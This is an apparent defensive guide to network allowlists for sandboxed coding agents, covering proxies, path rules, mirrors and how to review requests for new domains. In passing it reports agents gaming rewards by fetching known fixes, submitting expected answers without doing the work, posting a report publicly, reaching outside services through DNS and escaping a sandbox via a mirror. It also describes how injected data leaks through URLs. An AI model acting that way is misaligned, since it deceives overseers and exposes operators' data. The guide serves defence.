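On each of two tasks, they ran GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex 100 times with no limits and 100 times with all limits in place to find the source of the added cost. On a program-compiling task, the success rate stayed at 84% but the median cost rose to 2.9 times the original. On an image-recognition task, the success rate fell from 90% to 29% and the median cost tripled. They read all 200 restricted runs and attributed 97% of the added cost to workarounds, in which the agent rebuilt its tools from source code or looked for substitute data.

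These increases also combine the effects of all the limits. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, average cost was 1.75 times the original without root and 2.59 times with all limits. On the 50 tasks whose reference solution still worked, it was 1.18 times without root and 1.14 times with all limits. The increase is therefore concentrated in particular tasks, and an operator can often identify them beforehand by running a procedure known to work, such as the project's build script, under the proposed limits.

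An agent can also submit an answer without doing the work after a blocked download. In 13 runs of the impossible Hugging Face task, the agent submitted the number the test expected. The researchers examined one of these runs and found that the agent had neither obtained the file nor counted anything. They suspect that the model had seen the answer during training. The test accepted the number, and a user might have too, so a result produced after a blocked download needs a check that the agent had the data.

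### What these results imply for one more domain

The benchmark provides little evidence that a refused host is a necessary one, since most of the 21 domains that the researchers left out were not required for any task. If the list alone caused the entire 1.8-point loss, allowing all 21 domains would have recovered about three points, including the one task that the list ruled out. That is roughly 0.1 points per domain. This average applies to agents without root privileges that already had access to 205 domains, including the main package registries and code hosts. Adding the first package registry to an empty list would improve results far more.

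The study cannot show how short a list could get before agents fail to finish much of their work, because 205 domains is far from the minimum. Houlamy and colleagues take a narrower approach in SplitBench, their system for grading coding agents, where each task declares its own list of domains, but they did not measure how this affects the agents' success. Benchmark tasks also tend to need public software, which is often available from several sites, whereas a company's agent may need a particular supplier's live API, which no mirror can replace.

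Davidovich and colleagues did not measure security, and the leak experiments used a list of four domains and a single trusted host, with the attacker outside both. Together, the results don't show that a 205-domain list stops every leak while lowering success by only 1.8 points. That list included several known sinks, and nobody has measured how much the lists that stopped the leaks lower success.

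Domains also differ widely in how much they matter, which averages don't show. Hugging Face was involved in three of the seven tasks where the network limit alone broke the reference solution, including the only task the limit made impossible. Adding its domains would have helped more than adding most of the others, but it would also have added another host that is both a source and a sink.

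## Granting less than a whole domain

A request for a domain usually comes from a smaller need. An agent blocked at Hugging Face may need only one model file, and one blocked at GitHub may need to read only one repository. An operator can often meet that need by limiting which requests the agent may send to the host, which programs may send them, which account they may use, or when the network is open. Sometimes a stored copy is enough, and the agent doesn't have to contact the host at all.

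### Limits on the type of request

Every web request has a method, such as GET for fetching a page or POST for submitting data. Codex cloud has an optional setting that limits requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, has a similar setting. According to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, an entry marked "read-only" accepts only those three methods.

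Such a limit stops ordinary uploads and most changes the agent could make with a credential, such as publishing a package or deleting a repository. In OpenAI's example of the planted bug report, the script sends the commit in a POST request, so the limit would have stopped that leak. It does not restrict sources, because the agent can still read any text on the host.

Even under a read-only limit, data can leave in the address, either in the path or in the query string, the part after a question mark that holds search terms and similar values. The logs of a large package registry aren't open to outsiders, so the limit removes most of the risk of a leak there. It achieves little on a stranger's small site, because the owner can read the logs.

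An operator can restrict the addresses too. OpenShell rules can require a particular value in the query string, and path rules can confine the agent to a fixed set of pages. Even then, the choice of page conveys a little information to anyone who sees the logs. With 1,024 permitted pages, each request can convey 10 bits (2^10 = 1,024), so sending a 256-bit key would take 26 requests, which is very slow compared with an upload.

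The method is only a rough guide to what a request does. Git uses POST to download a repository, so a strict read-only limit breaks cloning. OpenShell's default rules therefore let Git send GET requests for a repository's list of branches and POST requests to the download address but not the push address, according to NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*. With GraphQL, a query language that GitHub's API accepts, a plain method limit has to allow both reads and deletions or neither, because programs send them to the same address, usually with the same method, and only the request body differs. OpenShell can read the body and apply separate rules to each operation.

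### Rules for single paths

Path rules are more precise, and a recent training project shows how they work. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the company General Reasoning trained groups of agents on 147 sets of tasks. Some tasks asked the agents to repair a public project whose real repair was already on GitHub. The researchers removed the repair from the copy in the sandbox, but in one later check, 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project or the repair from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the rest. The agents had found an easier way to get the reward, without any outsider tricking them.

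The researchers couldn't always turn off the network, because setting up a task meant cloning repositories and installing packages. Instead, they gave each sandbox its own policy at the egress proxy, which works through three stages:

1. It checks an ordered list of rules, each of which allows or denies requests by host, path and method.
2. It applies ready-made presets for common package hosts, including PyPI, npm, Ubuntu, Go and Rust, and for Hugging Face's file servers.
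3. It refuses everything else.

The order matters because a preset can allow what another rule was meant to block. Go's public module service will supply any later version of a project, including the one with the fix, so blocking GitHub alone would have left the fix available. Copies of the project under other owners' names also contain it. Zarov and colleagues therefore placed rules denying the project and its copies before the Go preset. For machine-learning tasks, they allowed model downloads from Hugging Face but denied its datasets.

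An operator who worries more about leaks than cheating has an easier job, because allowing two paths is simpler than finding every copy of something forbidden. Allowing only specific paths can block a host's upload pages, its comment threads and most projects posted by strangers. The agent can still read anything at the allowed paths, including planted instructions. The rules also need upkeep because a site can break them by moving its files, as Google found with its long list of script paths for Maps.

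A trial period helps with this. The Avalon proxy and OpenShell both have an audit mode that logs requests a policy would block without blocking them, but in OpenShell it is the default. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains that the proxy logs requests that break a method or path rule but still forwards them until the operator changes the setting to "enforce". The sample policy at the end of NVIDIA's schema reference marks the npm registry as read-only but leaves out that setting, so if an operator copied it, the proxy would log each upload and still let it through.

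### What inspection costs

A proxy can apply method and path rules to HTTPS traffic only if it decrypts the traffic, and every program in the sandbox must then accept the proxy's certificate. OpenShell creates a new certificate authority for each sandbox at startup, which limits the damage if someone steals its key. It then has to set six environment variables, because Node.js, Deno, Python's Requests library, curl and Git don't all look for certificates in the same place. A program that looks somewhere else will reject the connection.

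Even the agent program can have this trouble. Claude Code normally trusts the certificates installed in the operating system, but according to Anthropic, a copy installed through npm can do so only with Node.js 22.15 or later. With an older version, the user has to point Claude Code to the certificate separately. Other programs never reach the proxy. For example, Anthropic's guide to secure deployment says that Node.js's built-in fetch function ignores the usual proxy settings unless the user has version 24 or later and turns on an option.

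A proxy cannot inspect some connections. A few services require the program to present its own certificate, which fails if a proxy decrypts the connection along the way. Database protocols and other non-HTTP traffic have no methods or paths to check. OpenShell lets operators exempt such hosts from inspection, but it then doesn't apply path rules or insert credentials for them.

Because the proxy can read every secret that passes through it, whoever runs it also has to restrict access to the machine, keep secrets out of its logs and install updates promptly. For an individual developer, that may be more work than the agent saves. A company that runs an inspecting proxy for its staff has already done most of this work.

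### Tying a host to one program

OpenShell requires each allowlist entry to name the programs that may use it, so adding a host doesn't open it to everything in the sandbox. When a program opens a connection, the proxy finds the process responsible and uses the operating system's kernel to identify which file it is running. It also checks the programs that started the process. The first time the proxy encounters a program, it records a hash (a fingerprint of the file), and it refuses the connection if the file later changes.

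With such a rule, Git can contact github.com but a Python script in the same sandbox cannot. This makes the host much harder to use as a sink, because a tricked agent can reach it only in ways the named program supports. Git can still push, so the rule works best with path rules.

Naming the program that may use a domain gives almost no protection when that program can run any code. OpenShell's default policy allows Node.js to contact Anthropic's API and bash to contact NVIDIA's model service, and both programs will run whatever code the agent writes. It also allows any program under a certain Python folder to contact the Python package hosts. That folder is in the sandbox's writable area, so the agent can add programs to it. Operators should name special-purpose programs in folders that the agent cannot change.

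These rules add little overhead, but they break when a program moves. A new Python environment or container image may put the same tool at another path, and the build then fails even though the host is on the allowlist.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

If an agent needs to log in to a service, the operator can keep the credential outside the sandbox and have a proxy add it to each request. Anthropic's deployment guide and *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's security team, both recommend this. An attacker who tricks the agent then can't steal the credential and use it after the session ends.

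The agent can still use the credential while the sandbox runs, so the operator also needs a token with limited access. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends short-lived tokens that only one service accepts. When an agent acts for a particular person, the paper suggests exchanging that person's token for a more limited one that identifies both the person and the agent, so the service can limit the request to what both are allowed to do.

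Even when a proxy adds the operator's credential to requests, the agent can still use a stranger's. OpenShell deals with this for model providers by giving programs a made-up address, inference.local. The proxy intercepts requests to that address, adds the provider's key and forwards them. NVIDIA warns operators not to also put the provider's real host on the allowlist, because the agent could then contact it directly with a stolen key.

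Claude Code's masking has some practical limitations. It depends on the experimental decryption option, but fails safely without it because the service receives the placeholder and rejects the login. Anthropic's proxy has to re-sign requests to Amazon's cloud with the real key, because each request carries a signature calculated from the secret key and the request. The proxy cannot do this for streaming uploads or for links signed in advance. On macOS, Claude Code blocks a masked credential file completely, so tools that log in with that file stop working in the sandbox.

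A user can mask only part of a file by giving a pattern that identifies the secret. On Linux, if the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code leaves the real file readable by default. Anthropic recommends the stricter "deny" option when the file might contain a secret that the pattern misses.

A custom tool avoids decryption. The agent might call a tool that accepts a few Git commands, while a program outside the sandbox logs in to the code host and carries them out. The sandbox then needs no allowlist entry for the code host, and the agent can do only what the tool offers. Text the tool returns can still contain planted instructions. Someone also has to write the tool and make sure it rejects harmful requests.

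### Restricting a service to the operator's own account

The most direct way to stop an agent from using a stranger's key is to block requests that carry it. Anthropic does this for its own API in Cowork, where the proxy passes only requests with the session's own token. An operator who doesn't run the service needs the provider's help. Microsoft, Google and GitHub each let a business customer's proxy add a header naming the permitted organisation, and the service then rejects accounts from any other. In Amazon's cloud, a customer can route traffic through a private endpoint and attach a policy that limits which organisation's accounts and storage the traffic can reach.

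This keeps the agent out of outsiders' accounts while leaving the service usable. But the agent may still be able to use the operator's own account to share a file publicly or invite an outsider, so the operator should turn off outside sharing for any account the agent uses. Documents in the account can also contain text from suppliers or customers. The header methods require a proxy that decrypts traffic, and a company that works in its clients' accounts has to list each of those accounts.

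If the service applies the restriction only at login, it won't stop a request that uses an API key or token someone obtained earlier. An operator can test this by creating a second account, putting its key in the sandbox and checking whether the service refuses it.

OpenAI (2026) uses a related control for its own staff's use of Codex. Codex must log in through ChatGPT and only to the company's own workspace, which keeps that use under company rules and in company logs. This control governs the agent program's login, but the post describes no check on keys that sandboxed code might send. The post's sample settings allow *.openai.com, so blocking another OpenAI customer's key would require a separate control.

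### Opening the network only for setup

When the network is open only during setup, as in Codex cloud by default, the agent can't fetch content from the setup hosts or send data to them while it works, so the operator doesn't need to write path rules for them.

A program left running after setup might still have an open connection when the next phase begins. In the Avalon sandboxes, the proxy closes every connection from the setup phase, including those still waiting for a reply. The agent's first command runs only after the new policy is in force. A sandbox that only checked new connections against the shorter list would leave existing ones open.

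Setup also has its own risks, because packages often run scripts when they install. In Codex cloud, these scripts have full internet access while the environment holds its secrets. No model is reading text during setup, so planted instructions have no effect then, but malicious code could leak the secrets directly. Giving setup its own allowlist, as Zarov and colleagues did, limits where such code can send the secrets. The packages' READMEs also stay on the disk, where the agent may read them later.

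The main drawback is the planning required, since leaving a library out of the setup script means running setup again or briefly opening the network. NVIDIA's security team wants a person to approve each such exception separately and considers it inadequate for one approval to cover many later uses. OpenShell's own approval feature is less strict, because an approved host stays open until the operator deletes the sandbox.

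### Cached pages

An agent that only needs to read the web can use stored copies of pages. OpenAI does this for its own staff with a setting that allows Codex to fetch web content only from OpenAI's cache. The request goes to OpenAI, so the owner of the original page doesn't see it and cannot collect any data contained in the requested URL. This removes many places that could receive leaked data, including every small personal site whose logs a stranger can read.

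A cache provides this protection only if it never contacts the site on the agent's behalf. If it fetched a missing page at the agent's request, it would send the site the page's address, along with any data in it. OpenAI's post describes the setting but not how the company fills the cache, so an operator who wants the same protection from another product should ask the vendor how its cache handles missing pages.

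A cached page can still contain a planted instruction, and an attacker who publishes one may only have to wait for the cache to copy it. Users also lose access to recent changes, pages behind a login and live APIs, though these losses are usually small when reading the documentation of an established library. The setting applies only to Codex's web tool. Commands in the sandbox follow the domain list, so the list still has to be short.

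### Package mirrors and how to harden them

A package mirror stores copies of software as a cache stores copies of pages, so the public registries can come off the allowlist. The agent still receives code and READMEs that outsiders wrote, but the mirror's owner can hold back new releases or block known bad ones. The operator also takes on the risk that an agent will use the mirror's own network access, as the agents in the July 2026 incident did to get out of their sandbox.

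Besides treating the mirror as if it faced the internet, GitLab recommends three precautions:

- Limit the mirror's own outgoing connections to the registries it serves. Someone who takes over the mirror then gains little from it.
- Block the functions a build never uses. A build only downloads files, so it has no reason to contact the mirror's administration pages, its settings or the function that renews access tokens.
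- Watch for unusual traffic. Normal use consists of short connections and small downloads that mostly succeed. Long connections, large outgoing transfers, repeated requests for packages that don't exist and any call to an administration page all deserve an alert.

The limit on outgoing connections is probably the most valuable of these, because it still works when an attacker uses a flaw the mirror's maker doesn't know about. However, public registries accept uploads, so a compromised mirror could still send data to one. If the firewall in front of the mirror can inspect requests, it should allow only downloads. Each sandbox should also have its own read-only login to the mirror, so agents cannot leave files there for one another.

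A mirror needs storage, updates and someone to read the alerts. A company with dozens of agents can serve them all from one mirror. A developer with one laptop would usually do better to install packages during setup, because a neglected mirror may be more dangerous than the registry it replaced.

### Reading two repositories on a public code host

Suppose an agent maintains a program that depends on two public GitHub projects, example-org/parser and example-org/schemas. It has to read new versions as they appear, and the user asks for github.com. In OpenShell, an entry equivalent to an ordinary allowlist line would open the host to every program:

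```yaml
github:
  endpoints:
    - { host: github.com, port: 443 }
  binaries:
    - { path: "/**" }
```

The narrower version adapts a rule from NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, which limits an agent to one repository. It leaves out the line that permits pushes and adds a second project:

```yaml
github_read:
  endpoints:
    - host: github.com
      port: 443
      protocol: rest
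      enforcement: enforce
      rules:
        - allow:
            method: GET
            path: "/example-org/parser.git/info/refs*"
        - allow:
            method: POST
            path: "/example-org/parser.git/git-upload-pack"
        - allow:
            method: GET
            path: "/example-org/schemas.git/info/refs*"
        - allow:
            method: POST
            path: "/example-org/schemas.git/git-upload-pack"
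  binaries:
    - { path: /usr/bin/git }
```

The name git-upload-pack is confusing, because the server is the one uploading. It is the address from which Git downloads.

| Request from the sandbox | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Git downloads one of the two projects | Allowed | Allowed |
| Git downloads any other project | Allowed | Refused |
| Git pushes code | Allowed, if the agent has a token | Refused |
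| A program reads issues or comments | Allowed | Refused |
| A script contacts github.com | Allowed | Refused |

Under the new rule, GitHub is no longer a practical sink. Git still sends a little data when it downloads, but GitHub doesn't show that data to outsiders. The two projects remain sources, and strangers as well as maintainers can supply the content, because GitHub keeps the code from pull requests at the same address and Git can download it if the agent asks for it by name. Release files and large files in separate storage use other addresses and would need their own rules.

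The rule protects the sandbox only if no other entry opens the same host. NVIDIA's complete sample policy has a block for installing Python packages that lets Python contact github.com and api.github.com without inspection, so a script could still reach any project there. Another block lets Node.js read files from any public project through raw.githubusercontent.com. The operator has to remove these hosts or restrict them in the same way. One of the tools in the Python block downloads Python from GitHub, so the operator should install Python during setup.

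Both projects are public, so the agent needs no token. NVIDIA's tutorial has the user paste a token into the conversation with the agent, which puts it in the sandbox and the model's context. If the projects were private, it would be better to have the proxy add a token that can read only those two.

The operator can test the rule by trying to download one of the two projects, download a third project, push to a test branch, and contact github.com from a Python script. Only the first attempt should succeed. If the agent needs just one fixed version of each project, the operator can download both during setup and leave github.com off the agent's allowlist.

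## Deciding on a request for a new domain

Narrower grants give a reviewer more options than yes or no, but the reviewer still has to choose one, often while a colleague waits for a build to finish. A review works better if it considers the task and the sandbox before the host. People in a hurry tend to start with the host and ask whether they trust the company behind it.

### Seven questions in order

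A small team can work through these questions for each request and record the answers in a few lines:

1. **What task needs the host, and could a host already on the list do the job?** The requester should name the file, package or page the agent was trying to get, because the host in an error message may belong to a download the task doesn't need. In the benchmark by Davidovich and colleagues, agents could do almost every task without the domains missing from the list.
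2. **What private data and credentials does the sandbox hold?** The answer should cover everything the agent can read, including files outside the project, and everything it can do with credentials that a proxy adds for it.
3. **Is the host a source, a sink or both?** The reviewer has to consider everything the host offers, not just the function the task needs.
4. **What can the host itself reach?** It may fetch web pages on request, run automated jobs or connect to internal systems.
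5. **What does the current list already permit?** A new source is more dangerous if the list already has a sink, and a new sink is more dangerous if it is the first.
6. **What is the narrowest grant that works?** This may be a single path, a mirror, a stored copy or access during setup only.
7. **When does the grant end?** The reviewer can set a date or name an event, such as the completion of a particular feature.

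The reviewer asks about the task first because the answer can end the review within a minute. The reviewer then asks what the sandbox contains, because that determines how much the other answers matter. If it holds one public repository and no credentials, the reviewer can approve most well-known hosts quickly. The question of the narrowest grant comes late because the reviewer needs to know what the host does before deciding which functions to block.

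PromptArmor published four checks in May 2026 that help to identify a sink:

- Does the service issue web addresses to individual users that those users can monitor?
- Does it have an API that would accept an upload made with an attacker's key?
- Does it have places, such as online forms, where an attacker could collect what the agent submits?
- Does someone untrustworthy control the domain?

A yes to any of these questions is enough to treat the host as a sink. PromptArmor sells security services, so it benefits when companies worry about their allowlists, but a reviewer can check most of the answers in the host's own documentation. The four checks cover only leaks, so a host that passes them all can still supply planted instructions or let the agent delete something.

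Asking whether a new domain would let the agent reach other sites often reveals functions that have little to do with the request. For example, some model providers' APIs also offer web search, which bypasses the sandbox's proxy. Houlamy and colleagues blocked this in their grading system by letting agents use the provider's API only to run the model, unless an operator decides otherwise.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, recommends reviewing each new capability alone and in combination with the others. Access to sensitive data and the ability to send messages may each seem acceptable, but together they allow a leak. The guide also recommends time-limited grants over permanent ones.

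If the answer is no, the requester needs to know why. OpenAI suggests telling people which limit blocked the task and what evidence would justify an exception. An explanation also helps the agent. The proxy that Zarov and colleagues built sends the reason with each refusal, so tools fail at once instead of hanging.

### Private data, outsiders' text and a way out

A reviewer who knows what the sandbox holds and what the host does can often use a rule of thumb to decide on a request. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker can influence, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one prevents this kind of theft. Allowlisted sources provide the exposure and allowlisted sinks provide the way to communicate out, while the private data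 depends on what the operator puts in the sandbox.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a limit. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

Meta based its rule partly on Willison's trifecta and partly on a 2019 guideline for Google's Chromium browser. Under that guideline, programmers may combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025, in *Chromium Docs*).

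Under Meta's rule, the same domain can be acceptable in one sandbox and unacceptable in another. Suppose three teams ask for unrestricted access to github.com:

| What the sandbox holds | Before | With github.com | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open-source project, no credentials | A | A and C | Approve |
| Private code, with packages from a mirror | A and B | A, B and C | Refuse or supervise |
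| Private code and production access, with only staff-written text | B and C | A, B and C | Refuse or supervise |

In the second sandbox, github.com adds a way for data to get out. In the third, the agent can already change important systems, so the main danger of adding github.com is that text from strangers could steer it. That agent resembles one of Meta's examples, an internal coding agent that stays within the rule by filtering what it reads by author.

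Meta's rule also covers harm other than theft. Suppose the open-source team lets its agent publish releases through a proxy that keeps the publishing token outside the sandbox. The agent has no secret to steal, so the trifecta is incomplete, but a planted instruction could still make it publish a harmful release. Under Meta's rule, the ability to publish counts as access to a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties.

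Meta's diagram originally labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that an agent that takes untrustworthy input and can change things can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that such an agent should have access only to systems that don't matter for security. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk", which also describes an approval under this rule better than "safe" does.

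If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, for example by a person who approves actions. But people often approve actions they should refuse. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used the test to promote its automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, the decline over time is a good reason to decide on domains outside the agent's session instead of at its prompts.

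Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a task. It can research on the open web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it gets access to internal systems. Any planted text it has read could still mislead it, but it could no longer send private data out.

Neither rule protects against a misbehaving agent. An agent that reads only trusted text can still post private data to an allowed site by mistake. Meta warns that its rule doesn't cover agent mistakes or excessive privileges.

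### Estimating the cost of an approval

These rules treat an obscure weakness and an open upload service alike if both complete the set of three. A reviewer who wants to compare grants can estimate how much each adds to the expected loss from planted instructions:

**Expected loss added per year = followed injections per year × increase in the chance that a route exists × loss per leak**

A followed injection is a planted instruction that the agent encounters and obeys. The middle factor is how much adding the domain raises the chance that such an instruction gets data out through a listed domain. This chance can be below 1 even when a known sink is listed, because the instruction may be to send the data to an unlisted host.

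Suppose a team runs an agent 2,000 times a year on private code and wants to let it install packages from a public registry. All the figures here are invented. If 0.1% of the runs meet a planted instruction and the agent follows half of those instructions, it follows one a year:

2,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 1

The team expects a leak to cost $200,000. Allowing the whole registry would add the list's first sink and raise the chance of a route by 0.5. A mirror would raise it by only 0.02. Either would save someone 20 minutes in each of 300 runs, and the team values an hour of work at $90, so the yearly benefit is:

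300 × ⅓ hour × $90 = $9,000

| Grant | Increase in chance | Expected loss added | Benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole domain, list without a sink | 0.5 | $100,000 | $9,000 | Refuse |
| Mirror, same list | 0.02 | $4,000 | $9,000 | Approve |
| Whole domain, list that already has a sink | 0.05 | $10,000 | $9,000 | Refuse, narrowly |

If the mirror would cost more than $5,000 a year to run, the team should install packages during setup or do without them. The $4,000 expected loss is an average, so in any one year the team has a 2% chance of losing $200,000. A large company might accept that risk, but a two-person firm might not survive the loss.

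The same domain adds a tenth as much to the annual cost of the list that already has a sink, though the domain itself is no safer. If there were a 0.6 chance that the existing entries gave a planted instruction a route, that list would already cost $120,000 a year, and the new domain would raise this to $130,000. The team should work on removing the existing sink. If the team succeeds, the new domain will again add about $100,000 a year.

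### How reliable the estimate is

Nobody knows how often agents encounter planted instructions. In an April 2026 study of public web pages, Google found that most apparent injections were harmless examples in research papers, educational posts and security articles. An SC Media article from the security company Sophos cites the same study for a 32% rise in malicious attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. That figure describes a trend in web pages, so it doesn't show what share of coding sessions encounter a planted instruction.

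The share of instructions that an agent follows is easier to measure, but the results vary enormously. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each on several products. Replacing the invented 50% with its results changes the decision on the package registry:

| Share followed | Basis | Whole domain adds | Mirror adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Invented | $100,000 | $4,000 |
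| 19.03% | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | $38,060 | $1,522 |
| 5.83% | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review | $11,660 | $466 |
| 0.09% | Recent Claude models, without permission checks | $180 | $7 |

The whole domain passes if the agent follows fewer than 4.5% of planted instructions. With auto mode on, none of the attacks on the Claude models succeeded, so the domain seems to pass for a Claude user. However, repeated runs of one scenario are likely to have similar results. If each scenario counts only once, zero successes in 72 is compatible with a true rate of about 4%, which would put the added loss at about $8,000.

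Attackers also adapt, but the attacks in that test were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't among those tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues that Willison summarises, examined 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

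Less than three weeks after Anthropic published its figure of zero, Rehberger described an attack that got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Claude Code was using Opus 5 in auto mode, and the attack began with a request to summarise a web page. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main version of the attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two other versions succeeded in three of five and four of five. Three in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so the test doesn't give a usable figure for the formula, but it does show that the success rate of a new attack can be far from zero.

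It is also unclear whether this attack would count as a followed injection. Willison accepted a reader's point that the model never obeyed malicious instructions from the website, and called the attack a "confused environment attack" instead. The leak would harm the operator just as much either way, so the first factor should cover every run in which an outsider's material leads the agent to do harm.

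An agent can also misbehave without an attacker, which adds a loss that the injection rate doesn't measure. Inside Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt. *Tracekit Box* (2026) cites a case from OpenAI in which an agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through DNS. If one run in 10,000 would leak data unprompted when it had the chance, the team's 2,000 runs a year would include 0.2 such cases. With the whole domain allowed, that adds $20,000 to the expected annual loss (0.2 × 0.5 × $200,000), more than twice the benefit, even if the agent resisted every planted instruction.

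The formula is better for comparing grants than for deciding whether one is safe enough. The whole domain adds 25 times as much expected loss as the mirror (0.5 ÷ 0.02), whatever the team assumes about injections or the damage from a leak. The ratio depends only on how much easier it is to get data out through the domain than through the mirror, which the team can investigate by reading documentation and testing the host.

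### The case for a fixed rule

Some operators will prefer a rule that needs no estimates, such as "no sink in a sandbox that holds secrets". A reviewer can apply it in minutes, and two reviewers are likely to reach the same answer. Estimates are easier to adjust to get a preferred answer. In the example above, changing the increase from 0.05 to 0.04 reduces the added loss to $8,000 and turns a refusal into an approval. Nobody could show that either number was wrong, and the person choosing the estimate may be the one who wants the domain.

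Willison argues that a defence that works 99% of the time is not good enough for application security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. A low average risk is less reassuring when someone is trying to cause failures than when they happen at random. A fixed rule also stops the allowlist from growing through a series of small, reasonable exceptions.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, from OpenAI, is close to a fixed rule. It limits outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. Willison welcomed it in June 2026 because the limits don't depend on an AI model's judgment. But Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, said that users lose some functionality in this mode and that it suits people at elevated risk, not everyone.

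The main objection to a fixed rule is that it blocks useful work. According to the SC Media article, pilot projects have failed because their agents were too restricted to be useful, though it gives no figures. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people toward less governed tools. A developer who can't get a domain approved may run the agent without a sandbox, which is worse than almost any entry on the list. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a way to confine agents' code on Linux, acknowledges that a legitimate step often needs private data, untrusted content and network access at once.

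It proposes dividing the work into stages so that no stage both handles untrusted content and has network access. Package installation can follow the same principle. The installer gets network access but no private code, and the tests then run offline with both the code and the packages. This satisfies the fixed rule and still lets the agent complete the task. It works less well when an agent has to alternate between private data and a live outside service, because each result affects what the agent does next.

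Removing secrets can also satisfy the rule. Taking a production key out of the sandbox may be easier than finding a substitute for a host. Willison recommends giving coding agents only non-production credentials with strict spending limits. Removing secrets doesn't help when the code itself must stay secret.

For most teams, the fixed rule is the better default. They can use the formula to choose between grants that comply with the rule, and to consider an exception when none of those grants is enough for the task. NVIDIA recommends a similar combination for company networks, where users cannot override a list of forbidden hosts and other hosts are decided individually. For an exception, the reviewer should write down what OpenAI calls the "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing the agent could do before someone else has to make a decision. An exception is easier to justify for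 a host that can receive only a few lines of text than for one that could receive the entire codebase.

### Request one: a package registry

Suppose a team runs a coding agent on the private code of an online shop. The sandbox also holds a key to a test database of invented customers. The allowlist has one entry, the team's internal code host, which outsiders can't read from or write to. The team applies the fixed rule and uses a proxy that can inspect traffic. The team's estimates are invented, like those above.

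The agent tries to install a library that creates PDF invoices, and the proxy blocks registry.npmjs.org. A developer asks the team to allow it.

- **Task and substitutes:** The shop needs the library, and the internal code host has no copy. The agent needs new packages in about 300 runs a year.
- **Sandbox:** It holds private code and a key with little value outside testing.
- **Source or sink:** The registry is both, so an agent could publish the shop's code there for an attacker to read.
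- **Onward reach:** Limited for the public registry.
- **Current list:** It has no sinks, so the registry would be the first and would provide a complete route by itself.

The team refuses registry.npmjs.org and instead sets up a mirror that the agent can use only for downloads. Installing every package during setup would take less work, but the agent often finds partway through a task that it needs another one. The mirror can contact only the npm registry, and it holds back new releases for a week. Its allowlist entry lasts until the invoice project ends.

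Willison worries about a package whose instructions tell the agent to install a second, malicious package before running the tests. He doubts that an automated reviewer could catch this, because the step looks routine. The mirror might also deliver the malicious package, but it would then run in a sandbox with no easy way to send the shop's code out.

If the same request came from a sandbox that held only an open-source project and no credentials, the team could approve the registry directly.

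### Request two: a cloud-storage wildcard

The next developer is testing a tool that resizes product photos. The photos are in one of the team's storage buckets on Amazon's cloud, and the developer asks for *.amazonaws.com because it worked on a previous project.

- **Task and substitutes:** The agent needs to read from one bucket. The collection is too large to copy into every sandbox, and staff change it daily.
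- **Sandbox:** As before, with the shop's private code.
- **Source or sink:** The wildcard covers both, because it also matches buckets that belong to other Amazon customers.
- **Onward reach:** The wildcard covers many other Amazon services, some of which can run code or contact other systems. The bucket only stores files.
- **Current list:** The code host and the mirror. The wildcard would give an attacker the way out that the team built the mirror to avoid.

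The team refuses the wildcard and allows read-only access to the bucket's exact host name. Many customers' buckets share the same servers, so the proxy inspects each request and refuses any that names a different bucket. The proxy also adds a key that can read only this bucket, and the agent never sees that key. Before the developer starts work, the team tries to read a bucket in a separate account and to upload a file to its own bucket. Both attempts should fail. The allowlist entry expires after two months, when the developer expects to finish the tool.

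The team does not need the formula here. Allowing the exact name is enough for the task, so the wildcard would add risk without any benefit.

### Request three: a vendor's documentation site

The shop has hired a delivery company, and the agent has to write code that books deliveries through the company's API. The API is still changing, and a developer asks to allowlist the host that serves its documentation.

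The mirror has the company's client library, but the library's README describes an older version. A saved copy of the site would lack the examples, which load from the same host when someone opens a page. The agent therefore needs the live site for about six weeks, and it can read the site without a delivery account.

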